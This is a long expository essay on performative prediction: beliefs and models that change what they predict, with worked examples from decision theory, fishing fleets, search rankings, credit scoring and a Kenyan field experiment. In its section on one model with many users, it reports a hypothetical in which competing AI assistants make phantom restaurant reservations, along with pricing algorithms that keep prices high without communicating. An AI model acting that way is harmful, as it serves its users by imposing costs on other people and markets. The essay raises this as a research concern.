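Richard Pettigrew accepts such results and recommends choosing the beliefs that will be most accurate once their own effects are taken into account. As Marxen explains, Pettigrew thinks people find Emily's denial irrational because they rely on a rule of thumb that beliefs should fit the evidence. The rule is easy to use and nearly always leads to the most accurate beliefs, but it fails in bizarre cases. Sony's case weakens this explanation because there is nothing bizarre about students whose pessimism makes them fail.

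### Whose accuracy is it?

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, asks whether the standard arguments concern anyone's actual beliefs. Those arguments minimise a third quantity,

Σ P(w) I(q, w),

in which the probabilities of the facts stay the same whatever credences the thinker is considering.

Carr's main example has the same structure as Leap. A reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can do it. Suppose your credence is now 1/2. You know that if you became certain of success, you would succeed and your belief would be perfectly accurate. The formula nevertheless gives certainty an expected squared error of 0.5, because it includes possibilities in which you fail, even though you could fail only if you weren't certain. Carr concludes that the formula measures how close a list of numbers is to the truth,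 including in situations where nobody has those credences, rather than how accurate your belief would be if you had it.

The obvious fix is to score beliefs only in situations where someone has them, as the causal and evidential versions do. But this can undermine the rules the theory was supposed to justify. Suppose you will manage the handstand if and only if your credence in success is at most 1/2. Credences of 1/2 in success and 0 in failure then give the lowest total squared error, 0.25. These don't add up to 1, but Michael Caie argues that such credences can be rational.

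Carr prefers to keep the usual rules and give up the claim that rational belief aims at accuracy. In the handstand case, the teacher's information favours neither success nor failure, so a credence of 1/2 seems reasonable. It would be strange for the same evidence to support certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between. Carr therefore supports taking the world as given, but thinks nobody has yet explained why a thinker who wanted accuracy would do so.

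Greaves found that a version of causal epistemic decision theory handled most of the cases well, but no version gave the intuitive answer in cases like Imps. She took this to suggest that the ordinary idea of rational belief may not be about consequences at all. On that view, Emily can still take the bribe if accuracy is all she wants, but she would be pursuing a goal effectively, which is different from believing rationally.

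### Choosing among beliefs that come true

Bob presumably cares more about surviving than about his Brier score. Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, lets him use that preference. Abram Demski developed it with Scott Garrabrant and others. FixDT has two requirements:

1. The agent may adopt only fixed points, here meaning beliefs that are accurate once it has them.
2. Among those beliefs, it chooses the ones with the highest expected utility.

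In Leap, every credence meets the first requirement. If crossing the chasm is worth 1 to Bob and falling is worth 0, his expected utility equals x, his credence that he will make it, so he chooses to be certain that he will. An accuracy score rates certainty of falling just as highly. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once made, and a FixDT agent that wanted the bank to survive would choose 10%.

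FixDT treats ordinary actions the same way. Suppose engineers wire a robot's motor so that the chance of the motor turning on equals the robot's credence that it will. The robot can then turn the motor on by becoming certain that it will turn on, and doesn't need a separate list of actions. This is less odd given that, as Carr notes, some philosophers think people can't intend to do something without believing they will do it.

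The theory combines both approaches, because its first requirement takes the world as given and its second optimises with the agent's effect on the world included. It avoids the exaggerated 83.3% coin forecast, since 75% is the only forecast that matches the probability it produces. But it assumes that the agent already knows how its beliefs affect the facts, and if that effect has jumps, there may be no fixed point to choose, as with public forecasts. With the boss who switches at 1/2, Alice would have to replace the jump with a steep slope and settle on a credence near 1/2, even though the boss's decision would in fact be certain.

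The first requirement also applies regardless of what the agent wants. Alice may not make herself pessimistic to get the promotion, because 1/2 is the only credence that matches the chance it produces. Emily must believe that the child is on the grass even if her disbelief would bring the other ten out of danger. Konek and Levinstein would also call her disbelief irrational as a belief, but they could still recommend the act of adopting it.

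## When the agent's size and the order of moves make its effect matter

Bob is the only person whose confidence affects his jump, but most performative effects involve many people at once. When one fisher spends an extra hour at sea, slightly fewer fish are left for everyone else. Whether the fisher has any reason to take this into account depends on how much of the fleet they control. The order of events also matters, as it did in Newcomb's problem, because a choice can't change what people have already done.

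### From one boat to the whole fleet

Suppose each member of a very large fleet chooses an effort x, and m is the fleet's average effort. Each fisher earns

x(1 − m) − x²/2.

The catch per unit of effort, 1 − m, falls as the fleet fishes harder, and x²/2 is the cost of the effort.

A fisher with one boat among many thousands can't noticeably change m, so the fisher takes m as given, and the best effort is 1 − m. If every fisher does this, x and m are equal, so both are 1/2 and each fisher earns 0.125. If a single manager sets the effort for the whole fleet, m always equals x, and each boat earns x − 3x²/2. This is highest at x = 1/3, where each boat earns 0.167.

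Mathematicians call the fishers' problem a mean-field game and the manager's problem mean-field control. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, gives two conditions for an equilibrium of the game. The policy must be the best response to the population, and the population must be the one that results when everybody follows that policy. These conditions amount to performative stability for a crowd of agents instead of one. In mean-field control, the players cooperate to minimise a common cost, accounting for how the population changes with their policy, as in performative optimality.

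Laurière also describes computing the equilibrium directly by alternating between finding the best response and updating the population. This is the same procedure as retraining, and it can fail in the same way. If the whole fleet starts at 1/3, the best response alternates between 2/3 and 1/3 forever. In this case, the convergence theorem's εβ/γ is exactly 1. One of the remedies Laurière lists is to respond to the average of all past rounds, which brings the fleet to 1/2 on its third choice.

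A small agent loses almost nothing by treating m as given. Laurière reports that, under suitable conditions, if every player in a large finite game follows the mean-field policy, none can gain more than a small amount by switching, and this amount shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. In the fishing example, if the rest of the fleet stays at 1/2, someone who controls a share s of the fleet and allows for their own effect on m earns s²/(8(1 + 2s)) more per boat. This gain is about a millionth of what they were earning if they control one boat in a thousand, and an eighth if they control half the fleet.

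A causal decision theorist with one boat chooses 1/2, but an evidential decision theorist might still choose 1/3. If the other fishers reason the same way, choosing 1/3 is evidence that m is 1/3. The same argument supports cooperating with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the fleet consists of equal blocs that each control a share s. When a bloc raises its effort by one unit, m rises by s, which reduces each of its boats' earnings by sx. The best effort therefore satisfies 1 − m − x − sx = 0. Since all the blocs choose the same effort, m equals x, and x = 1/(2 + s).

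| Share held by each bloc | Effort | Earnings per boat |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 1/10 | 0.476 | 0.136 |
| 1/4 | 0.444 | 0.148 |
| 1/2 | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

A manager who controls the whole fleet (s = 1) but keeps fitting its effort to the latest catch rate leaves out the term sx. At x = 1/2 the manager can't see the mistake in the records, because no other effort would have earned more at that catch rate, yet the fleet earns a quarter less than it could. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant approach in ad auctions, traffic routing and recommendation as optimising each agent separately and treating the others as part of a fixed environment. That is a good approximation if one agent changes its policy alone, but not if a developer gives the same new policy to all of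 them.

Real fishers often do better than the game predicts. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2025) starts from evidence, associated with the economist Elinor Ostrom, that communities often avoid ruining a shared resource through local rules and mutual restraint. In one of its models, each person is partly selfish, to a degree set by a parameter λ. It runs from 1, for someone who takes the population as given, to 0, for someone who acts as if everyone will do the same. Applying this to the fishing example gives an effort of 1/(3 − λ), so a half-selfish fisher (λ = 1/2) with one boat behaves like the owner of half the fleet.

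Another of their models includes both people who cooperate with each other and people who don't. If half of the example fleet cooperates, the cooperators choose an effort of about 0.36 and earn 0.132, while the others choose about 0.55 and earn 0.149. Everyone earns more than the 0.125 they would get without any cooperation, but the fishers who don't cooperate gain the most.

### Performative power

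A fleet's share of the boats is easy to count, but a platform's influence over its users isn't. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, propose measuring the influence directly. Let U be the set of people who use a firm's service and F the set of actions the firm could take. If z(u) is person u's data now, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f, the firm's performative power is

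P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over everyone in U. In words, it is the largest average change in people that the firm could cause with any of its available actions.

The investigator has to choose whom to count, which actions to consider and how to measure change. For a video platform, z(u) could be the hours a viewer spends on radical content, or the length and style of the videos a creator makes. The definition doesn't require knowing the firm's aims, its prices or the boundaries of its market, which are often hard to establish for digital platforms.

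Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power gains little by optimising through its effect. If θ_fit is the best policy for the data from some earlier deployment, then

PR(θ_fit) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4L_zP,

where L_z is again the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. Every population the firm can bring about is within P of the current one, so any two of them are at most 2P apart. Replacing one population with another therefore changes a policy's loss by at most 2L_zP. The optimal policy can have gained at most this much from its own population, and the fitted policy can have lost at most this much from its own. On the earlier data the fitted policy was at least as good, so the total gap is at most 4L_zP.

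The firm gains nothing by steering if P is zero. Even when P is positive, the actual gain can be far below the bound, or zero. Suppose the forecaster of the biased coin currently announces 75% and could announce anything from 50% to 100%. The chance of heads can then move by at most five percentage points, so P is 0.05 and the bound is 0.2, but the forecaster can actually gain only about 0.004.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm without performative power to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. In their example, a traffic service does have this power, because with millions of users it affects the traffic it predicts. If a rival took some of those users, the service's predictions would affect traffic less, and its best prediction could change.

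In the biased coin example, forecasts approach the accurate 75% as more forecasters compete. Suppose the coin responds to the forecasters' average announcement, so each has an equal share s of the influence. Each then chooses θ = μ/(1 − ε(1 + s)). A lone forecaster announces 83.3%, two announce 78.6% each, and ten announce 75.6% each. Hardt and colleagues prove a similar result for firms that share a population and a loss function. As the number of firms grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable policy, but if all the firms collude, they choose a performatively optimal one.

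They also study lenders and other firms whose applicants pay to improve their features. If a loan is worth 100 to an applicant and the best alternative is worth 70, the applicant will spend up to 30 on meeting the lender's criteria. The lender has less power when applicants have better alternatives, and more when it can set separate criteria for each person. When two firms offer identical services and neither will accept a loss, each has zero performative power at a symmetric equilibrium. Neither can lower its cutoff without losing money, and a firm that raised its cutoff would lose every applicant to its rival.

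Applicants are still influenced even when each firm has zero power. They put effort into reaching the cutoff that both firms use, and the firms could raise it if they acted together.

### An experiment on search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power over people's clicks on Google Search. An antitrust case prompted the study. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, and the case partly concerned how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page.

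The researchers built a browser extension that 85 people installed. Whenever a participant searched, the extension hid the results page, chose an arrangement at random and displayed it, usually within about 40 milliseconds. Some arrangements swapped two of the top three ordinary results, some hid adverts or shopping boxes, and one left the page unchanged. A participant who repeated a search saw the same arrangement again. The researchers collected 56,971 clicks over five months and kept 45,625. They discarded each participant's first four days of data, in case knowing about the study had affected the participant's behaviour.

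Moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a relative loss of 44%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. For pages that normally had a shopping box, the researchers compared two versions. One showed a result in first place without adverts or boxes, and the other showed the same result in second place with the adverts and boxes restored. The lower position and the extra items together reduced the result's clicks by 66%.

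Google could do much more than swap two results, so its power over these clicks is at least as large as the drop of 19 percentage points. An earlier study of search adverts, which Hardt and colleagues reinterpret in the same way, found that the first slot received about 21% more clicks than the second because of its position.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks, so ranking these results by clicks would tend to confirm the existing order, even after a swap. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the rankings they tried as close to performatively stable. Google's original order seemed to reflect relevance, because its top result attracted more clicks in first position than the replacements did. But clicks under the current ranking are poor evidence that the ranking is the best one.

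The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. Only about 600 of the searches were on Bing, where the effect seemed larger but was much less certain. The 66% figure comes from the 3.2% of clicks that were on pages with a shopping box. The experiment measured only immediate clicks, so it can't show whether years of a particular ranking change what people want to find.

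To connect clicks to the antitrust case, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its visits from Google, 70% of them when it ranks in the top two results. If rearranging the results page removes about 53% of those clicks, Google can redirect roughly 30% of the site's traffic. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is an assumption.

### Promises about inflation

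Even a very powerful agent may find that its influence on people's expectations has run out by the time it chooses. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this point about economic policy in 1977. In a simple model in the same line, people form an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and agree wages on that basis. The central bank then chooses actual inflation, π, and its loss is

π²/2 − 2(π − πᵉ).

The first part is the cost of inflation. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which makes labour cheaper and temporarily raises employment.

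| | Bank chooses 0 | Bank chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People expected 0 | 0 | −2 |
| People expected 2 | 4 | 2 |

With πᵉ fixed, the slope of the loss is π − 2, so the bank chooses inflation of 2 whatever people expected. People who understand this expect 2, so inflation doesn't surprise them, employment doesn't rise, and the bank's loss is 2. If the bank could commit to an inflation rate before people formed their expectations, πᵉ would equal π and the loss would be π²/2. The bank would then choose zero inflation and have no loss.

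These are the incentives of Newcomb's problem. Choosing 2 reduces the bank's loss by 2 in either row, but a bank that people correctly expect to choose 0 does better than one they correctly expect to choose 2. A causal decision theorist would commit to 0 beforehand, but without that commitment would choose 2 once people had formed their expectations. Announcing zero inflation isn't enough, because if people believed the announcement, the bank would then gain 2 by breaking its word.

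Commitment can also be partial. If half of all workers wait to see the bank's policy before agreeing on their wages, a surprise affects only the other half. The bank then chooses inflation of 1 and has a loss of 0.5.

People who learn only from experience can also restrain the bank. Suppose they always expect last year's inflation. Higher inflation this year then raises next year's expectations, and a causal theorist counts that effect. A bank that gives each year 90% of the weight of the year before would settle on inflation of 0.2 without any binding promise, which is a better result than it gets when people work out its incentives.

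### The slower side leads

Platforms and their users rarely take turns as neatly as a bank and its wage earners. Both keep adjusting, and Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that how fast each side adjusts relative to the other determines which one leads.

Suppose an email company leaves its spam filter unchanged for months. Spammers have time to find the messages that get past it, so the company should choose the filter with their eventual response in mind. This makes the company the Stackelberg leader. Now suppose the company retrains the filter every few hours, while spammers change their messages once a week. A new message's success then depends mostly on the filter the company builds in response, so the spammers become the leaders and should choose messages for their effect on the filter.

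Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions on the losses and the learning methods, a large enough difference in how fast the two sides adapt leads to the outcome in which the slower side is the leader. They mention drivers for ride-sharing apps who have coordinated to log off. The resulting shortage leads the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and the drivers log back on. An algorithm that retrains quickly takes the population's behavior as given, so the population can easily steer it.

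Following can be better than leading. In one of the paper's examples, a company predicts an outcome from a feature by linear regression, and people can raise the feature by up to B to get a higher prediction. If the company leads when B is 2 and the true coefficient is 1, everyone raises the feature by 2, and the company limits its loss by using a coefficient of only 0.2. People's predictions rise by 0.4, and the company's loss is 0.4 above the unavoidable minimum. If the people lead, they raise the feature by only 1, because a larger change would make the company use a smaller coefficient. The company then uses a coefficient of 0.5. Predictions rise by 0.5, and the company's extra loss falls to 0.25, so both sides prefer this order.

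The people can lead in this way only if they act as a group. One applicant among thousands has no effect on the coefficient, so each does best by raising the feature by 2, however slowly the applicants adjust. If every applicant does this, the company's best coefficient is 0.2 again and the shared advantage disappears, as it did for the fishers. Zrnic and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the population as a single player with a common action. Drivers who log off together come close to acting as a single player, but ordinary loan applicants probably don't.

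### Credit scores that borrowers can inflate

How much a lender gains by moving first also depends on how borrowers can respond. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, study a lender who estimates the chance of repayment from a score a + bx, where x might measure a firm's assets relative to its debts. The lender learns the true values of a and b from old records of borrowers who had no reason to manipulate x. Once the lender publishes a formula, new borrowers can inflate x at some cost.

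Weaker borrowers have more to gain from inflating their figures, because raising a low score reduces the interest rate by more. The inflated figures make them look more like good borrowers, so a lender who re-estimates the formula gets different coefficients unless x never predicted repayment. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. It is closely related to the Lucas critique, that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

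Gamba and Hennesy compare two ways for the lender to respond. With a Nash model, the lender takes the borrowers' figures as given. The model is the best fit to the figures borrowers produce in response to it, so it is performatively stable. Whenever x has real predictive value, this model has a lower intercept, a lower slope or both than a model fitted to the old records. With a Stackelberg model, the lender allows for the borrowers' response in advance.

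When the cost of inflating x grows with the square of the amount, the two models are numerically similar, so the lender gains little by leading. The models differ much more when borrowers can add only a fixed amount or nothing. If x is a weak predictor, a lender that leads uses a slope below b so that few borrowers inflate it. If x is a strong predictor, the lender may use a slope above b to encourage all borrowers to inflate it.

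This can help because the lender can correct for inflation that is the same for everyone. Suppose the true score is 1 + 0.5x and every borrower adds 2 to x. If the lender lowers the intercept from 1 to 0, every borrower gets the same score as before. When x predicts repayment well enough, a single round of ordinary retraining can also reach an outcome in which everyone inflates.

The lender's predictions recover completely, but every borrower has paid to inflate a figure and gained nothing, like the students who had to buy coaching. The correction also weakens the regression example of Zrnic and colleagues, in which everyone shifts the feature by the same amount but the company's formula has no intercept. If it had one, the company could subtract the shift, and its accuracy would no longer depend on who moved first.

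### One model with very many users

A developer who gives one AI model to millions of people controls a large bloc, even if the model treats every request as a separate problem. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the field's main methods don't account for this. Developers train models on fixed data and test them on fixed benchmarks, but after release, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response.

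In the paper's hypothetical example, three competing assistants book restaurant tables in San Francisco. They learn to make phantom reservations to secure places for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every assistant does its job well, but fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner. Trivedi and colleagues also cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above competitive levels without communicating. The researchers expect the problem to grow as systems become more capable, because a system that exploits a pattern more aggressively gives others a stronger reason to change that pattern. They want developers to test models among other parties that adapt.

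This is mainly an argument from examples, and it doesn't establish how strongly any particular assistant affects its users. But the fishing model suggests that an assistant that serves the average of its users can be a worse choice for each of them, and better testing wouldn't remove this difficulty. Suppose one assistant advises half the fleet and limits its users' effort for their common benefit, while a rival finds the best effort for each user separately. The first assistant's users earn 0.132 and the rival's earn 0.149. The first group is still better off than if both assistants ignored their effects, but any one of its members could earn more by switching to the rival.

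Trivedi and colleagues also worry about speed, since developers can change a model in days while skills, laws and customs take months or years to change. Zrnic and colleagues' results complicate this worry. A company that constantly retrains on its users' behaviour may follow them if they can coordinate, whereas one that leaves a model unchanged for a year gives everyone time to adapt to it and is more clearly the leader.

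Developers could measure some of these effects as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did, by randomly varying what each user sees. But they assumed that the arrangement of one search page doesn't affect how people respond to another. This is reasonable for clicks but not for driving directions, because each driver's route changes the traffic for other drivers. If a developer gave new directions to a few randomly chosen drivers, traffic would barely change, and the test would miss the congestion that results when every driver gets the same directions.

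## Whether an agent can learn how the population responds

An agent can optimise through its effect on the population only if it can estimate that effect. Its own records may be a poor guide, because past data reflect how people behaved under past policies. Robert Lucas made this point about economic policy in 1976, and it is known as the Lucas critique.

Suppose inflation has varied randomly around 2% for years, people expect 2%, and only unexpected inflation raises employment. The records will correctly show higher employment in years when inflation was above 2%, but this relationship holds only while people expect 2%. A central bank that treats it as fixed might aim for 5% inflation to raise employment, but people would come to expect 5%, and employment would fall back to where it started.

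The Lucas critique led many economists to look for microfoundations, which are assumptions about individual behaviour that they could use to predict how a population would respond to a new policy. An agent can try to learn its distribution map the same way, or it can vary its policy and observe how the population responds.

### What the data from one policy leave open

If a forecaster has always announced a 75% chance of heads for the biased coin, and it has landed heads 75% of the time, the forecaster can conclude only that μ + 0.25ε = 0.25. Many combinations of μ and ε satisfy that equation.

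| Strength of the effect, ε | Bias without the forecast, μ | Heads after a forecast of 75% | Forecast with the lowest performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.30 | 75% | 71.4% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 75% | 83.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 75% | 100% |

More tosses after a 75% forecast, however many, would not distinguish the four coins, because they all behave identically after that forecast. The forecaster has to announce a different one. A single different forecast is enough here, but only because the chance of heads changes linearly with the forecast.

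The distribution map is much harder to learn for models with many parameters. Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, point out that learning it requires many deployments with different parameters. Assuming a formula for the map reduces the number, but the formula may be wrong. They instead assume that people consider only a few options. A college applicant can raise a test score but can't change their age or school, so all that matters to the applicant is the chance of admission at each score they might get. Applicants from different schools may face different chances under the same policy, so the college can observe many different responses from a single deployment.

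Varying the policy can also harm the people subject to it. A bank that raises interest rates for a random group of borrowers will learn how rates affect default, partly by causing some of those borrowers to default. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) leaves the social harm of deploying worse models to gather data as a question for future work.

### Assuming that people respond perfectly

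An agent with a good enough model of individual behaviour could predict responses without trying many policies on people. The usual model in strategic classification assumes that people know the decision rule exactly and change their features whenever doing so leaves them better off on balance. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that this model describes populations badly and leads to unreliable conclusions.

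If a lender accepts everyone with a credit score of at least 620, a perfectly rational applicant either raises their score to exactly 620 or leaves it alone. Scores should therefore pile up at 620, with a gap just below it, because anyone that close would make the effort to reach it. This holds even if some applicants find it harder than others to raise their score. But US credit scores from 2003, when 620 was a common cutoff for loans at the best rates, don't pile up there. Restaurant ratings on Yelp don't pile up at the points where the site rounds them up to the next half star, either. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did pile up just above the pass mark, because the teachers who marked the exams could push a student's score over it.

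The credit scores are weak evidence about individuals, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, because lenders use different cutoffs and look at other information. Still, a lender who used the model to predict the overall distribution of scores would have been wrong. The exams suggest that the model works when people know the rule and can control the feature precisely.

The model's conclusions about stability are also fragile. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that stable classifiers no longer exist if any fraction of the population, chosen at random, doesn't respond strategically. For the college that wants students with an ability of at least 60, a cutoff of 80 was stable when every applicant would buy up to 20 points of coaching to get in. If one applicant in ten never buys coaching, everyone who scores between 60 and 79 under that cutoff is an able student who didn't buy coaching, so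 the college lowers the cutoff to 60. Weaker applicants then buy their way to 60, and the college raises the cutoff a point at a time until it reaches 69. It then does better by going back to 60 and admitting the able students it has been rejecting, and the cycle starts again.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also show that, within a broad class of behavioural models, the standard model's optimal rule places the greatest burden on qualified people. A cutoff of 80 makes sense only if every able student will do what it takes to reach it. They suggest assuming instead that each person responds to a version of the rule with small random errors. The population's response is then smooth, stable rules exist even if some people don't respond, and the optimal cutoff is less extreme. This assumption is more plausible, but it is still an assumption, and the agent has to find out how large people's errors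 are and how hard it is for them to change.

### A field experiment in Kenya

The best evidence that a behavioural model can help comes from Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023). They were interested in lenders that set credit limits according to how people use their phones, a common practice in Kenya. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans themselves, so they built an app that paid each user based on predictions about that user. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi, who agreed to keep the app on their phones for about 16 weeks while it recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use.

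In some weeks, participants received a flat payment so that the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In others, the app offered randomly chosen rewards for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant had a particular characteristic, such as a high income. Only some participants saw the exact formula the app used.

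The behavioural model is simple. If a rule pays w for each unit of a behaviour, and changing the behaviour by an amount h costs a person ch²/2, the person's best choice is to change it by w/c. With the estimated costs, a reward of half a cent per action leads to about 14 extra texts a week but only one extra call. An ordinary rule minimises the average of

(y − a − wx)²,

where y is the payment the researchers want to make, x is the person's normal behaviour, and a is a constant. The robust rule minimises the average of

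(y − a − w(x + w/c))²,

so w now counts both as the weight in the rule and as a cause of the behaviour that the rule measures.

Adjusting the constant was enough for the lender because its borrowers all inflated their figures by the same amount. But in Kenya, people near the top of the range found it about twice as easy to manipulate their behaviour as people near the bottom, so a participant's number of texts partly measured skill at gaming the app. The robust rule put much less weight on outgoing texts and only slightly less on outgoing calls.

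| Typical error of the income payments | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, if behaviour stayed normal | $3.57 | $3.58 |
| Actual, formula hidden | $3.55 | $3.53 |
| Actual, formula shown | $3.68 | $3.48 |

When participants could see the formula, the robust rule's error was 5% lower for income, 4% lower for income and intelligence together, and 12% lower across all the characteristics tested. Showing the formula reduced performance across those characteristics by an average of 17% for ordinary rules and 6% for robust rules.

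These gains are encouraging but uncertain. The income comparison when participants were shown the formula relies on 90 weekly observations for one rule and 74 for the other, and normal phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The experiment also tested only one kind of performative effect, in which participants could change the phone use that the app used to predict their income, but not the income itself. A loan's terms, by contrast, can change whether the borrower repays.

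The results don't contradict Jagadeesan and colleagues. Each extra call raised the payment a little, so there was no cutoff to cross, and the researchers had measured the costs of manipulation instead of assuming them. By randomly varying simple rewards, they learned enough to predict how people would respond to more complicated formulas that nobody had yet used.

Björkegren and colleagues also used their estimates to simulate ordinary retraining. It came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse, and for intelligence it eventually did worse than a rule that had never been retrained. They also object that retraining reveals manipulation only through decisions that turn out to be mistakes. That may be tolerable when little is at stake, but it can do serious harm in lending or government.

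A lender that can't run such an experiment might ask people to guess. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and research staff, how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, using the guesses in the robust rule improved its simulated performance substantially for one characteristic and made little difference for the other.

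### When the population is also changing for other reasons

An agent that varies its policy over time has to separate its own effect from everything else that happens. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data in round t as a mixture,

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_tP_t,

where P_t is a population that the policy doesn't affect and α_t is its share of the data.

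Retraining is more stable when a large share of cases is unaffected by the forecast. The condition for convergence loosens from ε < γ/β to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest unaffected share in any round. In an earlier example, the outcome was 1 + 2θ and retraining diverged. Suppose that only 40% of cases respond this way, and the other 60% have an outcome c whatever the forecast. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable forecast by 0.8, so the forecast converges to 2 + 3c.

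But if c rises by 1, the stable forecast rises by 3, because the responsive cases amplify the change. Retraining can keep up if c changes slowly, but if c jumps every round, the forecaster always adjusts to an old value. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with always using the current stable policy, grows at most in proportion to how far the stable policy moves over time.

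An agent that estimates its effect by perturbing its policy has a similar problem. If it tries one policy this month and another the next, it can't tell whether a difference in results came from the policy or from outside changes. It can avoid this by using both policies at once, each on half of the population, so that outside changes affect both halves equally. As with driving directions, this fails if the two halves affect each other. With two policies per round and a convex performative risk, the average shortfall from the moving optimum shrinks to zero if the optimum's total movement over T rounds grows more slowly than √T. With one policy per round, the proven guarantee requires the movement to grow more slowly than the fourth root of T.

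### A large shift with an unknown cause

An agent can observe that its population has changed without knowing how much of the change it caused. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied how requests to language models vary. It used WildChat, a million requests from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. The study set up 192 comparisons between periods, user groups and places, and trained 81 models on a total of 4.68 million requests.

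Each comparison used two models, one trained on requests from, say, Tokyo and the other on requests from California. Both answered new requests from California, and a third model judged the answers. The model with mismatched training lost 73% of the time on average, and 88% of the time when the mismatch was between groups of users, such as early and late adopters.

This is strong evidence that a model's training data should resemble its users' requests, but it doesn't show that models change what people ask for. Requests may change over time because new people join, because users' work changes, or because users have learned from earlier answers what is worth asking. Only the last is a performative effect. The comparisons between places and groups involve different people, so the differences don't show that anyone changed. To isolate a model's own effect, researchers would have to vary the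 model at random, as the experiment on Google Search varied the results page.

### Errors that carry over

Retraining uses samples, so each new policy contains some error, and that error changes the population that supplies the next sample. In the coin example, a forecaster who sets θ too high by 0.05 raises the best θ for the next round by 0.01. If each round's sampling adds a variance of v, and a fraction k of any error carries over, the variance after each round is

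new variance = k² × old variance + v,

which settles at v/(1 − k²). For the coin, k is 0.2, and a confidence interval that ignores inherited errors is about 2% too narrow. If k is 0.57, the correct interval is about 22% wider than the one that ignores them.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this formula and tests it on a simulated lender whose interest rates drive away the safest borrowers. The table shows how often 95% confidence intervals contained the stable policy over 10,000 simulations.

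| Method | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One round of fitting | 82% | 4% |
| Retraining, ignoring inherited errors | 95% | 92% |
| Retraining, including inherited errors | 95% | 97% |

The intervals after one round fail mainly because they estimate the best response to the starting policy, which may be far from the stable policy. Ignoring inherited errors matters much less when feedback is weak, but the agent usually doesn't know how strong the feedback is. Gao and colleagues estimate it by changing each parameter slightly and collecting a new sample each time, so a policy with 20 parameters would need 20 extra deployments per round. Even then, the intervals are for the stable policy and don't show where the optimal policy is.

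### Changing people and learning about them

A successful policy can also make its data less useful. If a job centre sends the people with the worst prospects on training courses and they find work, its next sample contains fewer examples of what happens to such people without training. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how much worse a model can do on the whole population than on its training sample when people respond to its predictions. These limits loosen as more of the sample responds.

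In the worst case, the sample and the population respond in opposite ways. Suppose a company tests a traffic app in San Francisco, where drivers behave as the app predicts, and then releases it across the Bay Area, where drivers do the opposite. The test makes the app look accurate even though the test data don't represent how drivers across the Bay Area respond.

The researchers illustrated their results with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. For a model retrained on the changed records, the researchers could guarantee that logarithmic loss would be at most about 0.3 higher on the population than on the sample. For comparison, always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69. Random sampling accounted for 0.01 of the 0.3, and the 3% whose records had changed accounted for the rest.

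In a simulation with another 41,585 people, the researchers varied the share sent on training courses from 1% to 50% and assumed that everyone who went found a job. The guarantee weakened as the share rose. Because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible response, the model's actual error may not have grown at the same rate. Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise an illustration, since applying the theory properly would require records of past predictions, which are rarely available.

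One recommendation is to keep the model trained on the original sample, collected before anyone responded to the model, and to use later samples to estimate how many people respond. The job centre needs undisturbed data to learn what happens to people without its help, but it must also intervene with some of them to learn what effect its help has.

### Outcomes that the agent never sees

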